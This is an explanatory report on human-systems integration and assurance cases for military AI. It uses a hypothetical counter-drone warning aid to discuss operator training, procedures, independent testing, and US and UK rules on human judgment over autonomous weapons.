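# Human-systems integration in the assurance of military AI: training, procedures and independent testing

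## Human-systems integration, assurance cases and the path to fielding

Human-systems integration is the engineering and management work that fits a system to the people who operate, maintain and support it. For a military AI system, that means working out how many soldiers it needs, what they must learn before they use it, and what they do when it fails. Armed forces want these answers before they field the system, and engineers can set them out in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. Testers who did not help build the system can then check the argument by watching ordinary troops use it.

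The best-documented practice is that of the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025. The glossary of DoD Instruction 5000.95 defines human-systems integration as both an engineering process and a management effort, and the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page repeats the definition. It spans seven domains: manpower; personnel; training; human factors engineering; habitability (living and working conditions); safety and occupational health; and force protection and survivability. The domains depend on one another, so much of the work consists of trade-offs. For example, a clearer display may shorten the training course, and a smaller crew may need more capable people. Human factors engineering, which fits displays and controls to human senses and thinking, is only one domain, and Schwartz, Handley and colleagues warn against confusing it with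 the whole in *Human Systems Integration*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers.

The US Army began practising human-systems integration in 1986. Before that, according to Schwartz and colleagues, most projects centred on the technology and left the human side to training, and the resulting equipment was hard to use and expensive to staff. General Max Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, set up a directorate for Manpower and Personnel Integration, or MANPRINT, to deal with what the U.S. Army's *Human Systems Integration* (2014) calls "systematic inattention to human issues". The Office of the Secretary of Defense adopted the idea in 1987 and gave it its present name.

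Britain's Ministry of Defence calls the same work human factors integration. Its Defence Standard 00-251 also has seven domains. Unlike the American list, it has no separate entry for survivability or habitability, splits health hazards from system safety, and adds a social and organisational domain. That addition is useful for AI because who in a unit may overrule the machine is an organisational question.

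### A counter-drone warning aid

Suppose an army buys a warning aid to protect a small base from drones. A radar and a camera cover the sky. Software trained on recordings of past flights sorts moving objects into birds, friendly aircraft and suspected hostile aircraft, and flags the suspected hostile aircraft on a screen. An operator watches the screen and checks each flag against the camera picture. A crew chief decides whether to sound the alarm and whether to alert the people who control the base's weapons. The aid does not fire weapons. This division of work is an example of what engineers call function allocation, which assigns every task to a person or a machine and states who holds authority and responsibility.

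For this crew, manpower concerns whether two people can keep watch all night or the base needs several pairs in rotation. Personnel covers the aptitudes and experience the army selects for, and training covers what the course adds. Human factors engineers decide what a flag looks like and whether its tone can be heard over a generator. Noise and long hours at a screen fall under safety and occupational health. Survivability matters because the crew's shelter may be a target, and habitability matters because the heat and air inside affect how alert an operator is at four in the morning.

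Schwartz and colleagues use an air defence radar to show how human and technical performance combine. The measure of effectiveness for the whole system might be the probability of a positive detection, with separate measures of performance for the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify the target. The warning aid has the same structure. Its commander cares whether the alarm sounds in time, and good software scores are not enough to show that it will unless the operator also scores well.

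Several failures are foreseeable. The aid may miss a hostile drone, most likely one of a type absent from the training recordings, and an operator used to waiting for flags may no longer be searching the radar picture. It may mistake a bird for a drone, or an enemy may feed it deceptive signals. The software may freeze with the last picture still on the screen, and the crew may assume that nothing new has appeared. After an update, the aid may treat familiar objects differently from what the crew expects.

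Suppose 200 objects cross the radar's field in a night, two of them hostile, and the aid flags 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of everything else. On average the crew then gets 1.9 correct flags and 9.9 false ones, so about one flag in six is right. An operator who learns from experience that flags are usually wrong may ignore a correct one, while an operator who believes every flag will send the base to its bunkers about ten times a night for false alarms. The crew needs calibrated reliance, which means relying on the aid where it performs well and not where it performs badly. Good design helps, but much of the rest has to come from training and from procedures, the written steps by which a crew uses the system and carries on when it fails.

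### Claim, argument and evidence

In the frozen-screen example, an assurance case for the aid might include the claim that at least nine in ten crews that have taken the standard course will notice within thirty seconds that the aid has stopped, and will go back to searching the radar picture by eye. The evidence might be a trial in which testers froze the aid in front of twelve crews, and eleven noticed in time and made the switch. The argument would be that the trial supports the claim because the crews came from ordinary units, had taken only the standard course and had no warning, and because the software was the version that the army means to field.

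Without any one of those premises, the eleven successes are much weaker evidence. Engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. One defeater here is the small sample of only twelve crews. With eleven successes out of twelve, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from a little over 60 per cent to almost 100, so the trial does not establish a success rate of nine in ten.

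International standards describe the same parts of an assurance case. ISO/IEC (2011) required a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, and listed human factors among the usual subjects of a case. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the current edition, separates claims about a system's properties from the inferences used to derive them. Adelard, a British firm that makes a software tool for writing safety cases, defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. One of its examples is "Training materials have been reviewed". That claim could be true even if the course leaves operators unable to spot a frozen screen, so it becomes useful only when an argument connects it to what crews can do.

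A test report covers less than an assurance case. Testers can record that eleven of twelve crews noticed the failure without deciding whether that is good enough or whether it will hold for next year's software. A checklist covers even less, since an official who ticks "operator training complete" confirms only that the training took place, not whether it worked. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Pentagon's separate reviews of performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics can each pass a system that is dangerous as a whole. In its example, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, but nobody examines whether subtly altered sensor data could make the robot move unsafely. A similar problem could go unnoticed with the warning aid if one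 team approved the software and another approved a training course that taught the previous version.

Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that serve it, want a single argument to use all of these reports as evidence. Their top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The scope matters for the human part because, if the aid works with trained operators but fails with untrained ones, the claim can hold only if the scope specifies who may use it. They expect their method to speed up fielding, partly because programmes could reuse safety and security documents they already have. This is still a forecast, because the paper leaves templates, guides and examples to future work.

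### Who tests and who decides

A programme manager runs the acquisition and plans the tests. In the US Air Force, the programme office writes a master plan with performance thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points, according to the National Academies' 2023 report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*. This test strategy commits the programme to particular tests, measures and resources. If it does not include a frozen-screen trial, probably nobody will run one.

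The developer, usually a contractor, builds the system and produces the design documents and the first test results. Schwartz and colleagues count the contractor's human-systems integrator among its senior engineers and report that most projects have a joint working group in which the contractor and the customer share priorities.

Developmental testers work for the programme, or alongside it, to find faults while the developer can still fix them. They examine components, then the integration of hardware and software, then compliance with the contract, and report what does not meet the specification. For the warning aid, they would measure how often the software sorts objects correctly and how long a flag takes to appear. A Pentagon office for developmental testing issues guidance, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

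Operational testers assess whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system, under realistic conditions and with operators whose skill, experience and training match those of its eventual users. Each service has its own testing agency: the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC), the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence acquisition, stresses that these agencies are independent of the organisation that develops the system. According to a history by AFOTEC (2022), Congress expected independent testers to establish a system's operational effectiveness, meaning how well it performs its mission, and its operational suitability, meaning whether it is reliable, available and maintainable in the field. By November 1971 Congress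 required the services to submit operational test results before they bought new systems. Some on the Air Force staff saw no need for a new organisation and argued for internal changes instead.

Operational test agencies are only partly independent. They do not answer to the programme manager, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon. The Navy's agency advises the Chief of Naval Operations, according to AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations*, and the Army's command conducts both developmental and operational tests.

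Congress added a layer of oversight above the services in 1983, when it created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, an advocacy group that monitors government, traces the decision to failures such as the Sergeant York air defence gun. The director's office sets policy for operational tests, oversees how the services conduct them, and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) calls it the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work as intended. The office is independent of the developers and the services, but an archived DOT&E page places the director under the Secretary's authority, direction and control. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that large staff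 cuts in 2025 reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

The official who approves fielding, whom Pentagon policy calls the decision authority, weighs the testers' reports against cost, schedule and military need but does not run the tests. This official may decide to accept a risk that the testers have described. Kapusta and colleagues likewise define a system as assured only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it, so good test results alone are not enough.

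The National Academies describe a strict sequence for testing and fielding aircraft. A design that fails developmental test goes back to the engineers. If it passes, it moves to operational test, and if it fails there, it returns to developmental test. After it passes both, the service fields it, and declares an initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use it effectively.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

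That order assumes that troops will keep using the same system that underwent the final test. The National Academies committee judged that the old process, which clearly separates developmental from operational testing, does not work for AI.

Part of the trouble is that an AI system's capability depends on the data used to make it, as the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), another chapter of the same study, explains. The software learns what a hostile drone looks like from examples rather than from a rule someone wrote. The committee considers it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its simplest example is a model that mislabels an object because no such object appeared in training.

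This makes the limits of performance hard to state, and so hard to teach. A conventional radar's manual can list its range and known blind spots. Kapusta and colleagues point out that with many machine learning models, a small change in the input can change the output chaotically, and engineers usually have no formal theory that guarantees the behaviour. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult and that the methods are still emerging. An instructor can therefore tell the warning aid's crew that it caught 95 per cent of hostile drones in trials, but may be unable to tell them which drones it misses. Kapusta and colleagues suggest that explanations of the software's output could help users avoid some mishaps. Without them, operators and commanders may be unable or unwilling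 to trust its recommendations.

Training courses for older equipment seldom had to keep up with updates as frequent as those for AI. The National Academies describe a continuous cycle in which engineers monitor a fielded model, retrain it on new observations, and evaluate the new version under both the old conditions and the new ones. Each new version can change what operators must know. Suppose an update to the aid catches more small drones but also flags more large birds. An operator who learned on the old version that flags over the marsh are nearly always real will now trust them too readily. The result of the frozen-screen trial might still hold after such an update, since it concerned a failure that has little to do with sorting objects. A trial of how well crews tell true flags from false ones would have to be repeated, because its result applies only to the course and software version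 tested. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make any declaration of assurance depend on continued work to maintain it, with revalidation at intervals or after particular events. In a report on weapon test policy, GAO has recommended that the services require iterative testing and continuing input from users.

Many forward bases will lack the bandwidth to send data home for retraining, so the National Academies expect that some units will need people who can retrain and retest models on site, which is a new demand on manpower and personnel. Local retraining could also leave two neighbouring bases with warning aids that share a name but behave differently, and an operator who moved from one base to the other would bring the wrong habits along.

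## What the written rules require of training, procedures and the division of work

Whether anyone must retrain that operator depends partly on the authority of the document that mentions training. In the United States, an act of Congress binds the Secretary of Defense. Pentagon directives set policy for the whole department, instructions assign duties under that policy, and the services must follow both. Guidebooks explain policy to the people who carry it out, but programme managers are not required to follow them. Memoranda are harder to classify because some contain orders with deadlines, while others list principles that officials hope programmes will adopt.

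A 2021 memorandum on responsible AI has six tenets, covering areas including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about how they treated the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that programmes should implement the memo, but that it was "not a department instruction".

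Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to give a rate for the whole department, but the answers on monitoring still matter for training. If nobody monitors the warning aid's performance at the base, a change in its false flags since the crew took the course may go unnoticed. The division that helps teach the tenets was also short of staff. KJZZ reported that it had permission in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

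### What programme managers must do

Section 902 of Public Law 116-92, as quoted in DeLuca's Pentagon slides, makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for coordinating and managing human-systems integration throughout the department's acquisition programmes. The Secretary acts through the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. Under DoD Directive 5000.01, which governs the acquisition system, planning for this work will begin early in a programme's life.

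DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (April 2022), requires programme managers to plan human-systems integration early, continue it through the system's life and trade off its seven domains against one another. The instruction appears to be still in force, because the Department of War's human-systems page, which postdates the 2025 change of name, cites it. The page also lists the domains among the primary drivers of a design.

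The manager works with the service's training organisation to determine what operators, maintainers and support staff must learn, individually and as crews. The Army records the result in a system training plan. The plan for the warning aid might include a one-week course for operators, a shorter one for crew chiefs and a refresher after each major software update.

The instruction regulates a process but sets no pass mark for any particular system. A manager could comply by delivering a training plan on time, even if the planned course would leave operators unable to spot a frozen screen. The pass mark has to come from the requirements document or the test strategy. If the army wants nine crews in ten to notice a frozen screen within thirty seconds, someone has to write that standard into one of those documents before the contractor designs the course and the testers book their crews.

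### Autonomous weapons and their operators

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, has more specific rules on operators, but they cover only weapons. The department first issued the directive in 2012. It announced the current edition in January 2023, partly because its own rules require it to reissue directives at set intervals. A Pentagon official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*.

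The central requirement, in paragraph 1.2.a and carried over from 2012, is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A person does not have to approve every shot. Depending on the circumstances, a commander could exercise enough judgment by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target a weapon may operate. The 2023 edition also tied weapons that use AI to the department's ethical principles for AI.

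Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. If the warning aid were part of a weapon, its frozen screen would not meet the requirement to show status, even if the crew knew the manual well.

The services must also provide adequate training, doctrine and procedures, and review them periodically. These are meant to teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Section 3 of the directive requires realistic developmental and operational tests. When engineers later change the software, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. A weapon could pass that check even if its crew's habits were out of date. In the marsh example, the update might leave every safety feature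 intact, but the operator would still trust the flags too readily.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Before approving fielding, these officials must verify that the system's capabilities, interface, doctrine, procedures and training have been shown in practice to let people exercise appropriate judgment. The Deputy Secretary may waive the review, except for its legal part, when the military need is urgent.

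That second review comes close to requiring an assurance case for the human side, because it calls for a demonstration and covers training and procedures together with the equipment. But many weapons are exempt. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects its own targets under an operator's supervision is also exempt if it defends a fixed, occupied base against sudden or massed attack and engages only objects, such as drones or missiles. A counter-drone gun at the base could qualify. The rules on interfaces, training and testing would still apply to the gun, but the service that bought it would be responsible for compliance, without a check by the three senior officials.

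The warning aid does not fire weapons, so on its own it probably falls outside the directive. If the army connected it to the base's guns to point out targets to the gunners, the combination would normally count as a semi-autonomous weapon. The rules on trained operators and understandable displays would then apply, even if the aid's software and screen were unchanged.

### The overdue revision

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, directed the Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3, but no new edition had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), which cites the *Washington Post*. None seems to have followed by the start of December, so the 2023 wording on training, human judgment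 and testing still applies.

Outside analysts disagree about how much needs to change. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike has become a weapon system in its own right. It wants the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to cover that software, and the services to account for it in doctrine and training. Read broadly, that definition could bring the warning aid under the directive before anyone connects it to a gun. Its crew would then have a binding right to an understandable display and adequate training, but software that only advises would face more reviews.

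Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller revision. It argues that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights when the weapons are in use. The classification of the base's gun determines whether three senior officials must look at the crew's training, so a tighter definition could matter as much as a new training clause.

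Negotiations at the United Nations are only weak evidence of what rules the Pentagon will write, because a government may refuse an international commitment and keep a similar rule at home. RTVI, citing the *Post*, reported that American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions from a draft text on autonomous weapons in early September, including requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. According to the *Post*, the deleted provisions resemble parts of the current American directive.

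Yearly reviews would create extra work for anyone who maintains an assurance case. A claim that operators have the training required by Directive 3000.09 should name the edition, because a later edition might change the requirement even if the course stays the same.

### Guidance that programmes may ignore

The most detailed American guidance on testing the human side of AI comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which issued it in April 2024 and states that it is not binding policy. In it, the office lists 13 concepts for test planners to consider and asks programmes to submit a function allocation as part of the assurance case.

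For the warning aid, that document should settle the basic division of work and less obvious matters, such as who searches the rest of the radar picture while the operator examines a flag. Testers could then compare what crews do with what the designers assumed. Without the allocation, a tester who saw both people looking at the same flag might not know whether they had made a mistake or followed the plan.

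A programme manager who declines the request does not break department policy. The request gains force if the programme adopts it in its test strategy, or if the contract requires the developer to deliver the allocation. Either step has to come early, because a contractor may charge extra for a document that was not in the original contract.

Guidebooks for developmental testers have the same status. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing human-systems integration, calibrated trust and how people and machines work together, partly because problems found late lead to costly rework. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove operators or greatly reduce their role, and recommends repeated evaluation as the systems' capabilities grow. It also explains existing policy. Where a guidebook restates a clause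 of Directive 3000.09, the directive makes that clause binding on programmes. Independent operational testers have a separate manual.

### Release to the troops

The Army can also catch a weak course when it decides whether to release equipment to its units. It asks, among other things, whether the training has been approved and whether there is a human-systems integration assessment. Depending on the answers, it can delay delivery while the programme still has money and staff to fix a problem.

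Approval of a course does not show that its graduates can use the system. An assessment can be more informative if it describes the problems that specialists found and which of them remain. An official who knows only that an assessment exists learns little, so an assurance case for the warning aid should cite its findings. If the assessors had watched crews overlook the frozen screen, their report would be a defeater for the claim that crews would notice it, even though the report's existence satisfied the release question.

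The Pentagon has recently put more weight on speed for counter-drone equipment. On September 28, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to shorten approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one of the memorandum's five principles is that buying, testing or delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires the right personnel, policies, permissions and training. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

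Other parts of the memorandum make it easier to field a system before anyone has gathered that evidence. Officials will issue interim or conditional approvals if tests indicate low or manageable risk, while the longer paperwork continues. Departments must reuse one another's test results and other approval documents when commanders face the same threat. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

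There is a good case for these rules. A base without a warning aid remains exposed to drones while the paperwork is completed, and ExecutiveGov reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. But results about people transfer less easily than results about hardware. Suppose one service tested the aid with crews who had taken a two-week course, and a second service bought the same aid but taught it in two days. The radar and software results could carry over, but the result on the frozen screen should not, because the argument for it depended on the standard course. Whether the rules prevent that result from being reused depends largely on whether reviewers treat a shorter course as a material change.

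### British rules

Britain's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published Part 1, the directive, in November 2024, and it binds the ministry and the armed forces. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs, and designers to provide the means for them to gain it. Another requires clear human responsibility for outcomes and defined means of human control.

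These principles are less specific than the American interface rules, but they apply more widely. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, so the warning aid would fall under it whether or not it was connected to a gun. Each of the ministry's main organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance.

The human factors rules are separate and apply to all kinds of equipment. JSP 912 sets the ministry's policy on human factors integration, and Defence Standard 00-251 contains the technical requirements. A defence standard binds a supplier only if the ministry's project team includes it in the contract, but the team must follow the ministry's policy either way.

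Britain has also long required the argument itself. Defence Standard 00-056, again applied through contracts, requires a safety case, which is an assurance case limited to the claim that a system is safe. The American documents described above contain no equally general requirement, and the 2024 request for a function allocation is written for programmes that already have an assurance case to put it in.

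Because the standard covers only safety, it could leave out part of what the warning aid's crew does. If a wrong flag led gunners to fire on a friendly helicopter, that would plainly be a safety matter, and the safety case would have to cover how operators check flags. A missed hostile drone is harder to classify because the enemy causes the damage, so engineers might treat the miss as poor performance and leave it to the acceptance tests. A British project team that wanted one argument to cover both errors would have to ask for more than the standard requires.

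| Requirement | Document | Binding or advisory | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate human-systems integration across acquisition | Public Law 116-92, section 902 | Binding on the Secretary of Defense | Congress, through oversight |
| Plan human-systems integration, including training | DoD Instruction 5000.95 (2022) | Binding on programmes | The decision authority |
| Understandable interface, adequate training and procedures, realistic tests | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The service, with its testers |
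| Demonstrated training and procedures before fielding | Directive 3000.09, senior review | Binding for autonomous weapons that are not exempt | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman |
| Function allocation in the assurance case | Chief Digital and AI Office guidance (April 2024) | Advisory | Nobody, unless the test strategy or contract adopts it |
| Tests of human-systems integration and calibrated trust | Guidebook for developmental testers of AI (2025) | Advisory | Developmental testers, if the test strategy includes them |
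| Approved training and a human-systems integration assessment | Army release questions | Part of the Army's release process | The official who approves release |
| Personnel, policies, permissions and training in place | Counter-drone memorandum (September 2026) | Binding as a principle for approvals | Approving officials |
| Understanding of AI, human responsibility and control | JSP 936, Part 1 (2024) | Binding on the British ministry and forces | Responsible AI Senior Officers |
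| Human factors integration | JSP 912 and Defence Standard 00-251 | Policy binds the ministry; the standard binds suppliers through contracts | The project team |
| Safety case | Defence Standard 00-056 | Binding through contracts | The project team and any independent safety auditor |

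## How the human part of an assurance case is argued

A British safety case deals with accidents, so it could leave out a missed drone. Kapusta and colleagues define harm more widely, as damage to a mission as well as to people and property, so a case using their definition would have to cover both of the crew's possible errors. For the warning aid, the top claim of the human part might be that ordinary two-person crews who have taken the standard course can use the aid to warn a small base in time about hostile drones, by day or night, with up to 200 objects a night crossing the radar's field.

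The wording limits what the army may conclude. For example, the figure of 200 objects means the case does not cover a base beside a rubbish tip with a thousand gulls, however well the crews perform elsewhere.

### Setting the pass marks

The claim also needs numbers. Suppose the army wants an alarm for nine in ten hostile drones and no more than one false alarm a night. The aid flags 95 per cent of hostile drones, so the crew must act on about 95 per cent of the correct flags (0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.90). It also produces about ten false flags a night, so the crew must dismiss nine of them. An operator who believed or ignored every flag would meet one requirement and fail the other, so the course must train operators to meet both.

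The multiplication is valid only if instructors measured the crew's 95 per cent on the kind of flags the aid produces at a real base. If they measured it on clear daylight recordings, it will be too high for small drones at dusk.

Better software scores can make the human claim harder to meet. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes an imaginary chemical detector whose contractor is rewarded for catching attacks. The developers therefore train the software to avoid misses almost regardless of false alarms, which may become so frequent that troops cannot use the detector. The warning aid's contractor could do the same by raising detection from 95 to 99 per cent while letting the aid flag 15 per cent of everything else. The crew would then get about 30 false flags a night and have to dismiss 29 of them to stay within the limit.

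### Six claims and their defeaters

The top claim is too broad for any one trial to test, so the engineers break it into smaller claims. The table shows one way to do this, with one defeater for each claim. A real case would list many more defeaters.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Test that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function allocation: every task has an owner, and two people can do them all at the busiest hour | The function allocation, with task timings from a mock-up | When several flags appear together, nobody searches the rest of the radar picture | Stage three flags in a minute, fly an unflagged drone elsewhere, and record who looks where |
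| Procedures: a crew that follows the written steps can warn the base before a drone arrives | Walk-throughs of the steps with operators | Tired crews take longer than the walk-through suggests | Time ordinary crews late in a night shift, against drones at realistic speed |
| Training: the standard course brings ordinary soldiers up to both pass marks | Graduates' scores on recordings they have not seen | The developer chose the graduates, or its engineers taught them | Draw crews by lot from ordinary units, use army instructors, and test some weeks after the course |
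| Understanding of limits: crews know when they cannot count on the aid | Crews' predictions of what the aid will flag | The course's list of weaknesses is incomplete | Have outside specialists hunt for drones that the aid misses, then fly those drones against crews |
| Intervention: nine crews in ten notice a frozen screen within thirty seconds and search by eye | The trial in which eleven of twelve crews did so | Twelve crews are too few | Repeat the trial with many more crews |
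| Upkeep: the other five claims still hold after each software update | Version records, and a list of tests to repeat | The new version has the same average score but makes different mistakes | Give the new version to operators who learned on the old one, and repeat the flag-sorting trial |

A function allocation shows what the designers intended. When a person and an AI-managed sensor watch a wide area together, the Department of Defense wants testers to ask whether the two share the area or split it, whether the split changes, and who changes it. With the warning aid, the split changes at every flag, because the operator stops searching the whole picture and looks at one object through the camera. The allocation may assign the search to the crew chief at that moment, but the staged test would show whether the chief takes it over or looks at the same flag.

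The procedures claim depends as much on timing as on the right steps. A drone flying at 25 metres a second arrives 80 seconds after the radar detects it two kilometres away. If the crew needs 40 seconds to check the flag, agree and sound the alarm, people on the base have 40 seconds to reach shelter. A tired crew that takes 70 seconds leaves them ten seconds, even if it carries out every step correctly.

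The defeater for the training claim is that the graduates' scores, even if genuine, may not predict how other soldiers will perform. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to judge training on representative troops, and warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. The test takes place some weeks after the course because operators may forget part of what they learned before they first stand a night watch.

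The claim about limits is the hardest to support. The Department of Defense warns that software that learns from data may perform poorly at scattered points across its conditions of use. Specialists who look for missed drones can therefore add to the list of known weaknesses but cannot show that it is complete. The claim could instead be that crews keep searching the parts of the sky where the aid has flagged nothing. This habit protects the base even against misses nobody has predicted, and testers can observe it.

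The defeater for the frozen-screen claim is easier to remove, but doing so takes more crews. To support a rate of nine in ten with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 29 crews in a row without a failure, or 46 crews with only one failure. If the army cannot spare so many, it can weaken the claim to a rate of roughly two in three, which eleven successes out of twelve do support. Freezing the screen repeatedly in front of the same twelve crews would not help much, because they would start to expect it.

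A larger trial would still leave a second defeater, which is that crews might notice the failure and return to the radar picture but miss the next drone because they had not searched unaided for months. The Department of Defense discusses a related design in which a monitor switches from the learned software to a simpler, more dependable backup. Testers of that design must check both the switch and the backup's performance. If the backup is a person, they must also look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. The crew is the warning aid's backup, so the testers should fly a hostile drone after the screen freezes.

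Whether an assurance case stays up to date depends on who maintains it after the original contractor leaves. A contractor is typically responsible for a military system's performance only until fielding, according to *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report by ARLIS, a University of Maryland research centre, on a 2021 workshop about operational tests of AI. The service or another contractor then takes over. An engineer who retrains the aid two years later may never have seen the argument, and may not know that the flag-sorting result depended on the old version. The case should therefore list, beside each result, the software version and training course it came from.

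Even a good case of this kind does not give a single figure for overall confidence. If a reviewer were 90 per cent sure of each of the six claims, and the doubts were unrelated, she would be only 53 per cent sure that all six were true. In practice some doubts are related, because a poor training course would weaken several claims at once, and nobody knows by how much. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the difficulty of judging overall confidence as a drawback of the method.

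### Goal structuring notation

Engineers often draw these arguments in goal structuring notation, which Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning used to split one goal into several. A circle refers to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Other shapes hold context and assumptions, and a diamond under a goal shows that the goal still needs support.

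In a drawing of the example, the top claim would sit above a strategy such as "argue over each thing the crew depends on", with the six smaller claims in a row beneath. The frozen-screen trial would appear in a circle under the intervention claim, and the course and software version would appear in a context box. If nobody had yet planned a test of the upkeep claim, a diamond would make that gap easy to see, whereas readers might miss it in a long report.

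Software can keep such a diagram up to date. The Department of Defense refers programmes to AdvoCATE, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that records assurance cases in the notation. But a clear diagram can still present a weak argument. The circle for the frozen-screen trial looks the same whether the crews came from ordinary units or the developer's own staff, so a reviewer still has to read the report to find out.

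### What the published frameworks ask about people

Kapusta and colleagues give the most complete account of how a programme builds a case over a system's life, which they divide into three phases. In the first, developers describe how people will use the system, including foreseeable misuse, and how the AI, its operators and other systems will interact. They also write the claims and decide what evidence will count and how reviewers will accept it. In the second, they assess the system, fix the problems they find, check the fixes and repeat until the stakeholders accept the case. The third phase is upkeep after fielding, which includes feedback from operators.

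The order helps with claims about people. If the army sets the required level at nine crews in ten before the frozen-screen trial, nobody can decide afterwards that eight in ten was always enough. But little of the framework is about people. Operator training appears only as an example of how a programme might maintain assurance. Kapusta and colleagues leave each programme to set acceptable performance levels, choose methods and divide responsibilities. A developer could complete all three phases and submit a case with detailed claims about the software and only one sentence about the crew.

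The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems has much more on people. It reproduces the 13 concepts from the Chief Digital and AI Office and suggests how a test strategy should address each. The concepts include function allocation and training quality. The claim about limits corresponds to two others, operators' mental models (their beliefs about how the system works) and their awareness of the system's boundaries. The office wants testers to check whether those beliefs let operators predict what the system will do. Workload, situational awareness, and trust and reliance all affect whether a crew will intervene in time.

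The list of 13 does not include procedures. A programme that used it as the outline of its case could examine an operator's understanding, workload and trust without ever testing whether the operator can complete the written steps before an approaching drone arrives. The measures are also unfinished. The department says that methods to assess the quality of a team of people and machines remain incomplete, and the Chief Digital and AI Office found no ready-made measures for explanations of the software's output or for unexpected behaviour when people and systems interact.

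Any assurance case about a crew should include the department's advice that a good test result is weak evidence about other conditions unless testers also know whether the decisions behind it had valid reasons. For example, an operator who has decided to ignore every flag over the marsh will score perfectly on a night when only birds fly there. The score supports the training claim only if the testers also ask why the operator dismissed the flags, or fly a drone over the marsh.

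The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems has the clearest instructions on the argument itself. It tells programmes to break top-level claims down until evidence can support them, to draw that evidence from varied sources, and to record defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) along with a counterargument or mitigation. It also recommends a process called AMLAS for systems with machine learning components. The guidebook acknowledges that all this takes time and money, and that cases for complicated systems become hard to manage.

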